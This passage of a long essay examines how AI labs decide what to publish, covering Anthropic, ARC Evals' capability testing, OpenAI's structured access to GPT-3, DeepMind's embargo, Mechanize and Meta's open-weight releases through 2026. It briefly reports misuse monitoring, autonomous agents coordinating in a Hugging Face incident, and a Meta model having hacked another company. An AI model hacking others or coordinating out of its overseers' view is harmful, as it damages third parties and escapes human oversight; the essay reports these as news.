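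Some readers doubted that this was the whole explanation. In a discussion of *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who worry about AI risk, one asked why Anthropic was deploying Claude at all if this would intensify the race, and thought Anthropic should say so if the purpose was to pay for safety research. Another recalled that limited deployment began about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency company they described as Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested $300 million. The dates fit a commercial motive, but they fit Anthropic's explanation equally well, because ChatGPT came out in the same few months.

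A reader of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* on LessWrong had heard from an employee that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the field without leading it. But Claude seemed to the reader better than anything then available to the public, which they could reconcile with the employee's account only if other labs had stronger unreleased models. They were "quite scared" that two companies that said they cared about safety were racing each other.

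Anthropic's public commitment was vaguer than what the employee had described. It promised to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, meaning those of the most capable existing models. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests. Critics then accused the company's leaders of having led early employees and investors to expect that the company would not advance the frontier.

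### The case for telling people what models can do

In July 2023, Paul Christiano argued to other safety researchers that people can't prepare for dangers they don't know about. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose Evals team tested whether new models could do dangerous things. The team was unsure how much to publish, and at its request Christiano (2023) set out his own view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*.

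He wanted the team to share its tests and their results, and sometimes details of the agents it had tested. An agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal through a series of steps, such as searching the web and running programs. He argued that companies that underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and that governments respond to what AI can visibly do. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent.

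The cost is that impressive results attract investment. Christiano thought that earlier investment would use up easy improvements that companies would otherwise have made later, so later progress would be slower. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day in the future. He also guessed that a day in the future was worth about two days now, since researchers would then have dangerous systems to study and governments would be paying attention. On those numbers the gain and the loss cancel out:

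−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0

The result is sensitive to the first guess, and Christiano was sympathetic to values from 0 to 0.9 of a day. At 0 the world loses a full day, and at 0.9 it gains the equivalent of 0.8 of a day. So he did not recommend speeding up agents on purpose. He concluded only that acceleration would do much less harm than his colleagues feared, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times larger than that harm.

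His argument about who learns from publication does not depend on these numbers. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so a published test mostly informs everyone else. That seems right for test results, but less so for an agent's design, which a competitor could copy.

Christiano also believed that agents were an unusually safe kind of AI because they worked in steps that people could read and check. A LessWrong commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* disagreed, expecting companies to train models on whole tasks by trial and error, without dividing the work into steps designed by people. The commenter still thought that sharing information about capabilities was probably good. They had a point about training, since Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, described simulated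 tasks for this kind of training as central to how the leading labs now train their models.

Anyone who publicizes a dangerous capability risks being the over-optimistic actor in the unilateralist's curse. Christiano accepted that small groups should not go against the consensus about risk, but believed that most safety researchers agreed with him. He said he would become more doubtful if he learned that a majority in some relevant community disagreed. He also denied that silence was the safe default. A group that withholds its results on its own judgment may also do harm if publishing them would lead to better precautions.

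The Evals team moved cautiously toward his position. Within weeks it published an account of tests on GPT-4 and Claude, but left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. Governments and funders later wanted much more testing. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a network of government AI safety institutes committed to sharing information about capability tests. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, noted this commitment when it invited proposals for better tests.

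#### Interpretability

Safety researchers have found it harder to agree about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Seeing how a model reaches its answers might help people catch it deceiving them, but it might also help them build a better one. In 2022 a team based at Stanford developed a new kind of language model, H3, partly by testing designs on a small pattern-completion task from Anthropic's interpretability research.

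Soares argued in 2023 that interpretability researchers should keep their work private if they began to understand models well enough to advance the frontier. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who both worked on AI safety, proposed deciding case by case. Researchers would publish most work widely and show anything with obvious uses for capabilities to a few trusted people first. Their proposal resembles Anthropic's review. It also requires somebody to guess what a discovery will lead to, a difficulty Soares described in 2018.

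Wide publication has probably been the better choice so far. H3 did not displace the standard design, and interpretability research has needed many people to check one another's claims, including students and academics with whom no company would share its secrets. A closed safety group may never learn of its mistakes, much as the German physicists never saw the graphite figure that would have corrected their own.

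### Whether to work at a frontier company

EleutherAI had released models because safety researchers needed access to them. Anthropic decided to build its own models for the same reason. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and that some safety methods do not work at all on small models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone also has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected this to require using those models.

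Opponents reply that a company at the frontier needs a great deal of money, and that this need will change what it does. In his published notes *Anthropic*, the independent researcher Matuschak complained that the company's statement of its views left out incentives. He wrote that its founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and asked why they would resist. He also asked whether other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic admitted that research meant to improve safety could hasten the use of dangerous technology, and said it planned to make public commitments about when it would develop more capable models.

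When a cautious engineer turns down a job at a frontier company, the effect depends largely on who takes it instead. If the replacement is equally good but less cautious, the refusal achieves nothing and may make the company worse. If good engineers are scarce, refusing slows the company down. Employees who protest together can also change a company's plans, as they did at Google in 2018. Christiano leaned towards the view that individuals matter little to the pace of AI. He felt that the effects people feared from each new recruit, idea or product added up to more than all the variation in that pace.

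A safety researcher might still make a difference inside a company, because far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities. But this argument is easy to abuse, because people can use it to justify almost any job with "safety" in its title, including one that mainly makes a product easier to sell.

The disagreement has weakened what once looked like the most promising sanction, refusing to work for an offender. Safety researchers could not make frontier companies unacceptable employers while many of their friends and colleagues worked there.

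### What disapproval cost Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures and forecasts progress in AI. Safety researchers relied on its work, and some of its funders worried about AI risk. On 17 April 2025 three former staff members announced a company called Mechanize. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* that they wanted to make "the full automation of the economy" possible as soon as they could. They called the market "absurdly large", since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year.

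Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments, which are simulations of real work situations used to train AI. In each one, a model gets a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and software grades the result. An AI lab then uses the grades to train the model. This is a very pure form of capabilities research, although the company trains no models of its own.

The reaction was fierce. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor". Another critic saw the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capabilities work. *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (Arab Times, 2025) reported concern that the affair would damage Epoch's reputation, and quoted an Epoch director's sarcastic remark that this was just what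 they had wanted for their birthday.

Others thought the critics had misunderstood the founders. Barnett had long argued openly that people exaggerated the risks of AI, and Epoch had room for a range of opinions. On this view, the three had not betrayed a commitment, because they had never made one. Some critics answered that people who build their careers on safety funding still owe its supporters some restraint. If there was a norm, many people had assumed without checking that Epoch's staff accepted it.

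None of this visibly held the company back. Its backers included Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. By September 2025 it was offering software engineers $500,000 a year, according to AI News' *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025). In April 2026 it announced raising another $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, and Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* put its staff at 30 to 50. The new investors therefore received less than 2% of the company, a smaller share than one would expect if its reputation were frightening investors away.

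Mechanize may have suffered in ways that outsiders can't see. Some engineers probably refused to apply, which might partly explain the high salaries. But AI companies were paying very large salaries anyway, so the salaries are poor evidence of a boycott. Epoch may well have suffered more than Mechanize, because a nonprofit that publishes measurements depends on trust. Mechanize has no consumer products for the public to avoid. It needs investors, engineers and a few large customers, whose demand was growing quickly. Barber and Denain cited a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in a single year.

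MIRI and Conjecture had an easier task because they could choose employees who shared their fears and dismiss anyone who leaked. Most of MIRI's secrets would also have been hard to sell. Leahy, too, already shared the fears of the people who persuaded him in 2019. The founders of Mechanize, however, thought that faster automation would make the world much richer, so agreeing to hold back would have meant giving up something they considered good as well as profitable.

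The safety groups' policies also dealt mainly with what members disclosed, and left them free to make their own models more capable. Mechanize could sell its environments to a lab without publishing them. AI News, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic was one of the labs already working with the company.

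## Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish less for commercial reasons

MIRI and Conjecture kept research private because they feared what other people would do with it. From 2020 on, the largest AI companies also withheld more of their work, which was profitable for them.

### GPT-3 as a service

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, which lets other people's programs send text to a model and get text back, but it did not release the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work; the models were so expensive to run that few organisations except large companies could have used the weights; and OpenAI could cut off access if someone found a harmful use.

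The second reason is the weakest, because another company could have run the weights and sold access to small businesses, as OpenAI did. The other two were both reasons to offer a service rather than release the weights. With GPT-3, unlike GPT-2, the cautious choice also brought in money, so it is hard to tell from the decision alone how much safety mattered.

OpenAI used the control it had kept. Developers had to apply for access, and before an app built on GPT-3 could go live, OpenAI asked how risky it was, how freely it could generate text and who would use it. By March 2022, the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had also limited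 the length of the model's answers, but a trial suggested that these limits had little effect on violations.

OpenAI (2024) later gave a more serious example. Together with Microsoft, it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models to help with their attacks. Hackers with their own copy of the weights could have run the models without using OpenAI's service.

OpenAI soon widened access. In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. It ended the waiting list for the API in November 2021 and said that progress on safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). Both a cautious developer and one that wanted more customers would relax their rules as their safeguards improved.

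### Structured access

Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford set out a theory for this kind of release in *Structured Access* (2022). He argued that the debate about publication norms had focused too much on which information to share. A trained model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool, and a service lets people use it without having the file.

A developer can't easily divide a model into a safe part to publish and a dangerous part to hide. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would write offensive things, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Shevlane saw a similar problem in the staged release of GPT-2, whose smaller versions were worse at useful tasks as well as harmful ones.

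Structured access requires two kinds of control:

- *Use controls* determine who can use a system and for what. A developer can build them into the model or enforce them by vetting and monitoring users.
- *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or making their own version. For example, a developer can limit how many questions each user asks, which makes it harder to train a copy on the answers.

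Suppose a company wants to use GPT-3 to answer only mathematics questions. Its program can put each customer's question below a few sample exchanges, including one in which a chatbot declines to discuss a presidential election. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it will probably decline other questions that aren't about mathematics. OpenAI can see what the program sends and can cut off the company if the company removes the restriction.

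Structured access could also meet part of EleutherAI's demand for access to weights. Shevlane suggested that an outside researcher could send the developer a program for examining a model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. But he left open how detailed the results could be before they helped someone copy the model.

One objection to structured access is that it gives companies a great deal of power, which they may use to make money. Shevlane replied that giving everyone a copy of a model lets people do what they like with it but gives them no say in what others do with it. The weak would not necessarily benefit most, either. For example, a boss can install AI surveillance software to watch employees, who can't do the same to the boss. Shevlane wanted governments or independent bodies to set rules for access, but with GPT-3, OpenAI both judged the applications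 and collected the money.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published the method behind it. In March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the training method too, along with the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used, and the contents of the training data. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The report explained that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but its graphs showed computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see the trend without learning how much OpenAI had used.

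Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), the AI editor of *Fortune* magazine, that the company's secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. In an interview with The Verge, quoted on downes.ca, he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". His statements are good evidence because safety would have been the more flattering explanation.

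Sutskever also seems to have believed in the safety argument. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* quoted him as saying that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, and that open-sourcing would make no sense once AI became "extremely, unbelievably potent". Fox Business suggested that AI companies might also be secretive because they could face lawsuits over copyrighted material in their training data.

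The omissions kept rivals from learning how to build GPT-4, but the public could still use its abilities because OpenAI put the model on sale at the same time. Keeping the details from rivals could make the world safer if some of them were careless, but it did nothing to prevent misuse by OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI relied on safeguards in the model and on monitoring to prevent that. It also published a long "system card" about GPT-4's risks, including disinformation and cyberattacks, and promised to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how much to disclose.

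In 2019 the EFF warned that companies might use safety to justify ordinary commercial secrecy. OpenAI acknowledged its commercial motive, but it gave both commercial and safety reasons for the whole list of omissions, so outsiders could not tell which details it considered dangerous.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google had more to lose by publishing than most companies, because its researchers had invented much of what its rivals were selling. In 2017 eight of them published the Transformer, a design for AI models that OpenAI then used for GPT. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures reported by Sifted.

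Richard Socher, one of the CTRL researchers who had doubted in 2019 that developers could regulate themselves, told The Logic that before ChatGPT "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". ChatGPT then showed how much money companies could make by selling models. In 2023 Google told its researchers that it would publish AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by Fox Business. That April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab.

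On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had further tightened its publication rules. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and that DeepMind could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

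ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that DeepMind refused to publish some papers, including those that revealed sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and those that compared Gemini unfavourably with its competitors. DeepMind also blocked some work on the vulnerabilities of other companies' models because it didn't want to seem hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* named OpenAI as one of these companies. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ...".

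DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. The newspaper also printed a reply about responsible disclosure, according to *Shifting Tides* on joshuaberkowitz.us.

The seven anonymous scientists may not be typical, and outsiders can't check what happened to particular papers. But DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, and the scientists' explanation fits what Google had told its researchers in 2023. Safety hardly features in their account. Safety can be a good reason to delay a paper about a flaw in a rival's model while the rival fixes it, but not to suppress a comparison in which Gemini did worse.

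A researcher can lose credit for a discovery if another lab publishes first during a six-month delay, even though the delay is fairly short and the paper eventually reaches everyone. In 1940, Breit's committee protected physicists' claims by offering to have their papers published eventually with the original date. One scientist told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was "a career killer". Companies that want secrecy therefore have to offer researchers something in place of credit, and AI companies can offer a lot of money.

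#### Other companies' rules

By 2026 outsiders still knew about most companies' publication rules mainly through leaks and departing employees. In 2024 Semafor described Meta as the lone outlier because it still shared so much, but Meta later added an extra review before its fundamental research lab could publish. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that the change bothered Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab, so much that he talked to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist.

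The best-known dispute at OpenAI was about economics. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* described claims that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about job losses and preferred to publicise good news, such as the time its products saved workers. In *What OpenAI Stopped Studying*, Saunders criticised an OpenAI executive's rule against publishing problems without solutions. He pointed out that the rule lets the company choose which problems the public can discuss.

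Anthropic has long kept its capabilities research private, but said in 2024 that it would still publish all its safety research. None of the other three companies has drawn as clear a distinction, although Anthropic itself decides which research belongs in each category. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* observed in January 2026 that companies were now keeping research private that they might once have shared, which was slowing the spread of ideas.

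### Did researchers leave because they couldn't publish?

If researchers still expected one another to publish, they could punish a secretive employer by leaving. Hassabis once recommended leaving employers over ethical concerns, though he was not talking about publication. DeepMind has since lost many people, and some observers have blamed its publication rules.

The main figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks skilled workers, which provided them for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). In August 2026 Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, interns and non-technical staff, and it may have missed some people because it relied on public information.

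Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. DeepMind's share of the companies' hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, which his researchers thought might have made DeepMind less attractive.

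The ratio is a poor measure of discontent, because it also falls when a company hires fewer people. A lab that loses 50 people a year has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 600 and 2 to 1 if it hires 100. Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, the first month of Zeki's starting quarter, and Nolan does not explain how Zeki counted the Brain staff. If Zeki counted them as new arrivals, the 12-to-1 figure is too high. Zeki also collected its data before the last quarter ended.

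Where people went is more informative. At least 60% of those who left DeepMind in the preceding 12 months joined employers that also restricted publication: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Someone who mainly wanted to publish would gain little by joining Anthropic or OpenAI, and Meta was tightening its own rules. An earlier dataset from the investment firm SignalFire, reported by Fortune (2025), likewise showed movement towards Anthropic, with DeepMind's engineers almost 11 times as likely to move there as Anthropic's were to move to DeepMind.

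Employees who spoke to Nolan for an article earlier in August 2026 mentioned other reasons to leave, including aggressive offers from rivals and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. They were also frustrated that Google had fallen behind, especially in AI that writes software. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google said people regularly moved between technology companies.

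Some employees left for ethical reasons. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a 25-page proposal for limits on military use and surveillance that Google's senior policy staff neglected until the company had signed the deal. Turner's complaint was about the deal, not about what Google published.

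The publication rules may still explain some departures. ITdaily reported that a few scientists left directly because of them. In the last 12 months, specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind but only 15.6% of those who joined. An embargo on generative AI papers could explain this difference, but these specialists were also the people rivals most wanted to hire.

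A former engineer explained it slightly differently, saying that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 "were asked to build products for Google". Some well-known researchers left to start their own companies, including David Silver, who had led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI. They may have cared more about choosing their research than about publishing it, since start-ups also have secrets to protect.

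Leaving can also be hard. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that some senior researchers in Britain had contracts that barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year, on full paid leave. Such a contract delays a protest and makes it harder to connect a resignation with the publication rule that provoked it.

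The Zeki data therefore don't show that researchers still enforce openness by choosing employers. To find out whether they do, someone would have to compare researchers whose papers DeepMind blocked with similar colleagues whose papers it didn't block, and see who left and where they went. Google seems to have treated departures as a pay problem. According to one engineer, it offered some staff large bonuses and more shares to stay.

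Researchers who care about publishing also have fewer places to go when all the leading companies keep secrets. In June 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was trying to persuade academics to stay out of big technology companies and publish openly, according to The Information. Universities can let researchers publish openly, but they seldom have the computing power needed to build a frontier model.

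### How to tell safety from commercial secrecy

A company's motive for secrecy affects what it will do later. A company that keeps its weights private to make money may release them when that becomes more profitable, for example because a free model would help sell its other products. Outsiders can look for evidence of a company's motive in what it does.

| What to examine | Suggests safety | Suggests commerce |
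|---|---|---|
| What the company withholds | Dangerous details, even if rivals would not pay for them | Valuable details, even if they are harmless |
| When it publishes | When defences are ready | When its product is out or rivals have caught up |
| Findings that make its products look bad | It publishes them promptly | It delays or buries them |
| Who gets access first | Independent testers and academics | Paying partners |

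Google's 2023 rule delayed publication for commercial reasons, because it made publication depend on whether Google had had time to use a finding. DeepMind's six-month embargo is harder to judge. The delay is not suspicious in itself, since OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in stages. But OpenAI looked for misuse between stages, whereas a fixed embargo expires whether or not anyone has made the result safer.

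OpenAI's record is mixed. It gave GPT-3 to Microsoft on special terms, but it also gave academics access to study misuse. In its 2022 review it admitted it had been slow to deal with some abuses and had not filtered GPT-3's training data aggressively enough. In August 2026 it gave details of how autonomous agents had coordinated during an incident involving Hugging Face (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). By contrast, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an expert quoted in a Fortune headline called the report "meager".

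However, a company can promote its model by publishing bad news about it. A company that warns that its model could help hackers is also telling customers that the model is powerful, which is why some researchers distrusted OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. A better test of whether commercial interests limit publication is whether a company publishes findings that make its product look weak or unpopular, such as a lost comparison with a rival or evidence that customers will lay off staff. DeepMind and OpenAI allegedly held back such findings.

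Restraint that costs a company money is even better evidence that it cares about safety. Anthropic probably gave up sales when it chose not to release the first Claude in 2022, while OpenAI gained a business by keeping GPT-3's weights private. A company that profits from secrecy may still sincerely care about safety, but this is hard to verify until safety and profit conflict.

All these tests are limited because outsiders rarely know what a company has decided not to publish. Saunders compared the problem to medicine, where drug companies left failed trials unpublished for decades until reforms followed the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx. AI companies could likewise announce their safety tests before running them, so people would notice if the results never appeared.

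## Meta's open weights and the business case for release

Some companies can gain more by giving a model away than by keeping it private. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all its money from advertising and for years did not sell access to AI models. It gave away its best language models in 2023 and 2024, kept its next important one private, and in 2026 began giving models away again.

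### Llama, 2023–2024

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for it. Someone soon posted the weights on the forum 4chan and the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Once a single copy was public, anyone could get the model without being vetted by Meta.

That June two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of fraud, malware and harassment, and objected that it had distributed LLaMA in an "unrestrained and permissive manner", according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. They added that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors", according to MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*. Zuckerberg declined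 to comment but told employees that Meta was still committed to open science. VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 for free and allowed businesses to use it. "I believe it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open," Zuckerberg wrote, as quoted by Fortune (2023). The senators' disapproval had no obvious effect on Meta's release policy.

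Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and in July Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg (2024), in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, called it the first open model at the frontier. He now gave more political reasons for release, saying that open models would give more people the benefits of AI and keep a few companies from holding all the power. AI safety researchers replied that open models had already helped people make deepfakes and might later enable much worse harm. According to TIME, Zuckerberg thought most such fears unfounded. TIME also noted that the free Llama models had put financial pressure on Meta's competitors.

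### From closed models back to open ones

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and helps each person pursue their own goals. He still wanted to share its benefits as broadly as possible, but warned that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, Bellan (2025) interpreted this as a change of policy.

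In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* places it among the top five on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. Keeping the weights private disappointed many developers, because Meta's Llama had done more than any other model to make open weights normal at large companies.

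Meta changed course again on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) noted that this was Meta's first open model in more than a year. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and sell the model freely. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of its private Muse Spark models, a method called distillation. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it offered.

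#### Zuckerberg's case for wide distribution

The same day, Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that no single superintelligence could be good for everybody, because people want incompatible things. He thought safety would come from a balance of power among many people and businesses, each with their own AI systems. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the same ability, people would use it to repair their systems.

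The courtroom example works because opposing lawyers can counter each other. Defence against a new disease is harder, since someone has to develop, test and manufacture a treatment while people are falling ill. Zuckerberg was less confident about biology. He observed that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he proposed stricter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful cases began to appear, but that would come too late for any weights people had already downloaded.

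His argument also supports wide access more strongly than it supports open weights. Meta could give billions of people a free AI service and still watch for misuse. Open weights also give people independence from Meta, because they can run the model privately and keep it if the company later withdraws it. That is an advantage to anyone worried about concentrated power, since Meta is one of the companies that might hold it.

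Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The essay still got a mixed reception. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the new policy as an attempt to rescue a struggling AI strategy.

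#### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, a model it described as competitive with the world's best, and offered it only as a service. Alexandr Wang, who runs Superintelligence Labs, told Fried that Meta was "still committed to open source" (*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The company would not say whether it would ever release Muse Wonder's weights.

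Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with 816 billion parameters. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because open weights carry risks of their own, and that the model had met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. It published detailed test results with the weights but said the full evaluation report would be available "soon". If outsiders found a problem in that report, it would be too late to stop the release.

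The extra training seems to have weakened Meta's model only slightly. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that it lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point.

Zuckerberg had given a safety reason for caution in 2025, but commercial motives explain the timing of these decisions better than safety alone does. Meta withheld Muse Spark in April 2026 and gave away a more capable version six months later. Better safeguards and testing may have made the difference, but the market had also changed. In April, Muse Spark was one of the five highest-scoring models on the index. By October, Meta had a better model to sell, and anyone could download two stronger Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

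### Why give away a costly model?

Whether or not it released its models, Meta wanted strong ones for the assistant it offers across its apps and smart glasses. By the time it decides about release, it has already paid for training, so only the additional gains and losses from release should affect the decision.

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) analysed those gains, beginning with an argument that economists trace to Joseph Schumpeter. A company invests in new ideas partly because it hopes to be the only seller for a while. If everyone can copy an idea at once, customers pay less today, but companies may invest less in the next one.

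Bostrom then listed incentives that remain even when a company shares its ideas. Doing original research helps a company's staff understand what others discover. Copying takes time, so the company that had the idea first gets a head start. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when others use its idea. For example, a mining company that invents a better way of extracting ore still profits from its own deposits if rivals copy the method.

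#### Cheap complements

Two products are complements if making one cheaper helps the other sell. Suppose a business will pay up to $100 for an AI system that needs both a model and computer chips. If the model costs $40, the chip maker can charge at most $60, but if the model is free, it can charge up to $100. The chip maker gains when models become cheap, even if it has to pay for one itself. Lambert called this motive "commoditize their complements" and included Meta among the supporters of open models who have business reasons of this kind.

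Meta's case is less straightforward because it sells advertising. Cheap AI probably makes it easier for people to produce posts, pictures and advertisements for Meta's apps. Free models also make it harder for a rival to become a supplier that Meta can't do without. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence over what other developers built, even as its rivals earned more revenue by selling access.

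*Meta Sparks A Price War* observed that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, an advantage over labs that depend on subscriptions and API fees. PPC Land, a marketing news site, put that revenue at $59.36 billion in one quarter. It also found that Zuckerberg's August essay used the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and never used the word "advertising".

#### Outside improvements and recruitment

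When Meta releases a model, outside developers make it faster, cheaper and better, as GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* explained. In 2023, one of them wrote llama.cpp, a free program that let people run the first LLaMA on a laptop. Meta now lists llama.cpp among the programs that run Muse Spark Open. Rivals can use these improvements too, but work done on Meta's models is likely to suit Meta best. Releasing a model openly also helps people who want to misuse it. A critic quoted by GZERO Media called an open language model a "dream tool" for anyone trying to sow discord around elections.

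Bostrom also expected openness to help with recruitment, because researchers like to show colleagues and future employers what they can do. He thought this mattered most to the most talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from being noticed. Publishing papers seems to help recruitment more than releasing weights does, and openness seems to matter less to recruitment now than it did in 2016. Anthropic keeps its capabilities research and weights private, yet many people have left Google DeepMind to work there. Meta has had to spend heavily to build its new team despite its open releases.

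#### The weak market for a model that is behind

A company whose model trails the best has less to lose by giving it away. Zuckerberg wrote that customers always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given price, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company without a lead has to compete on price, which is difficult when a similar model is free.

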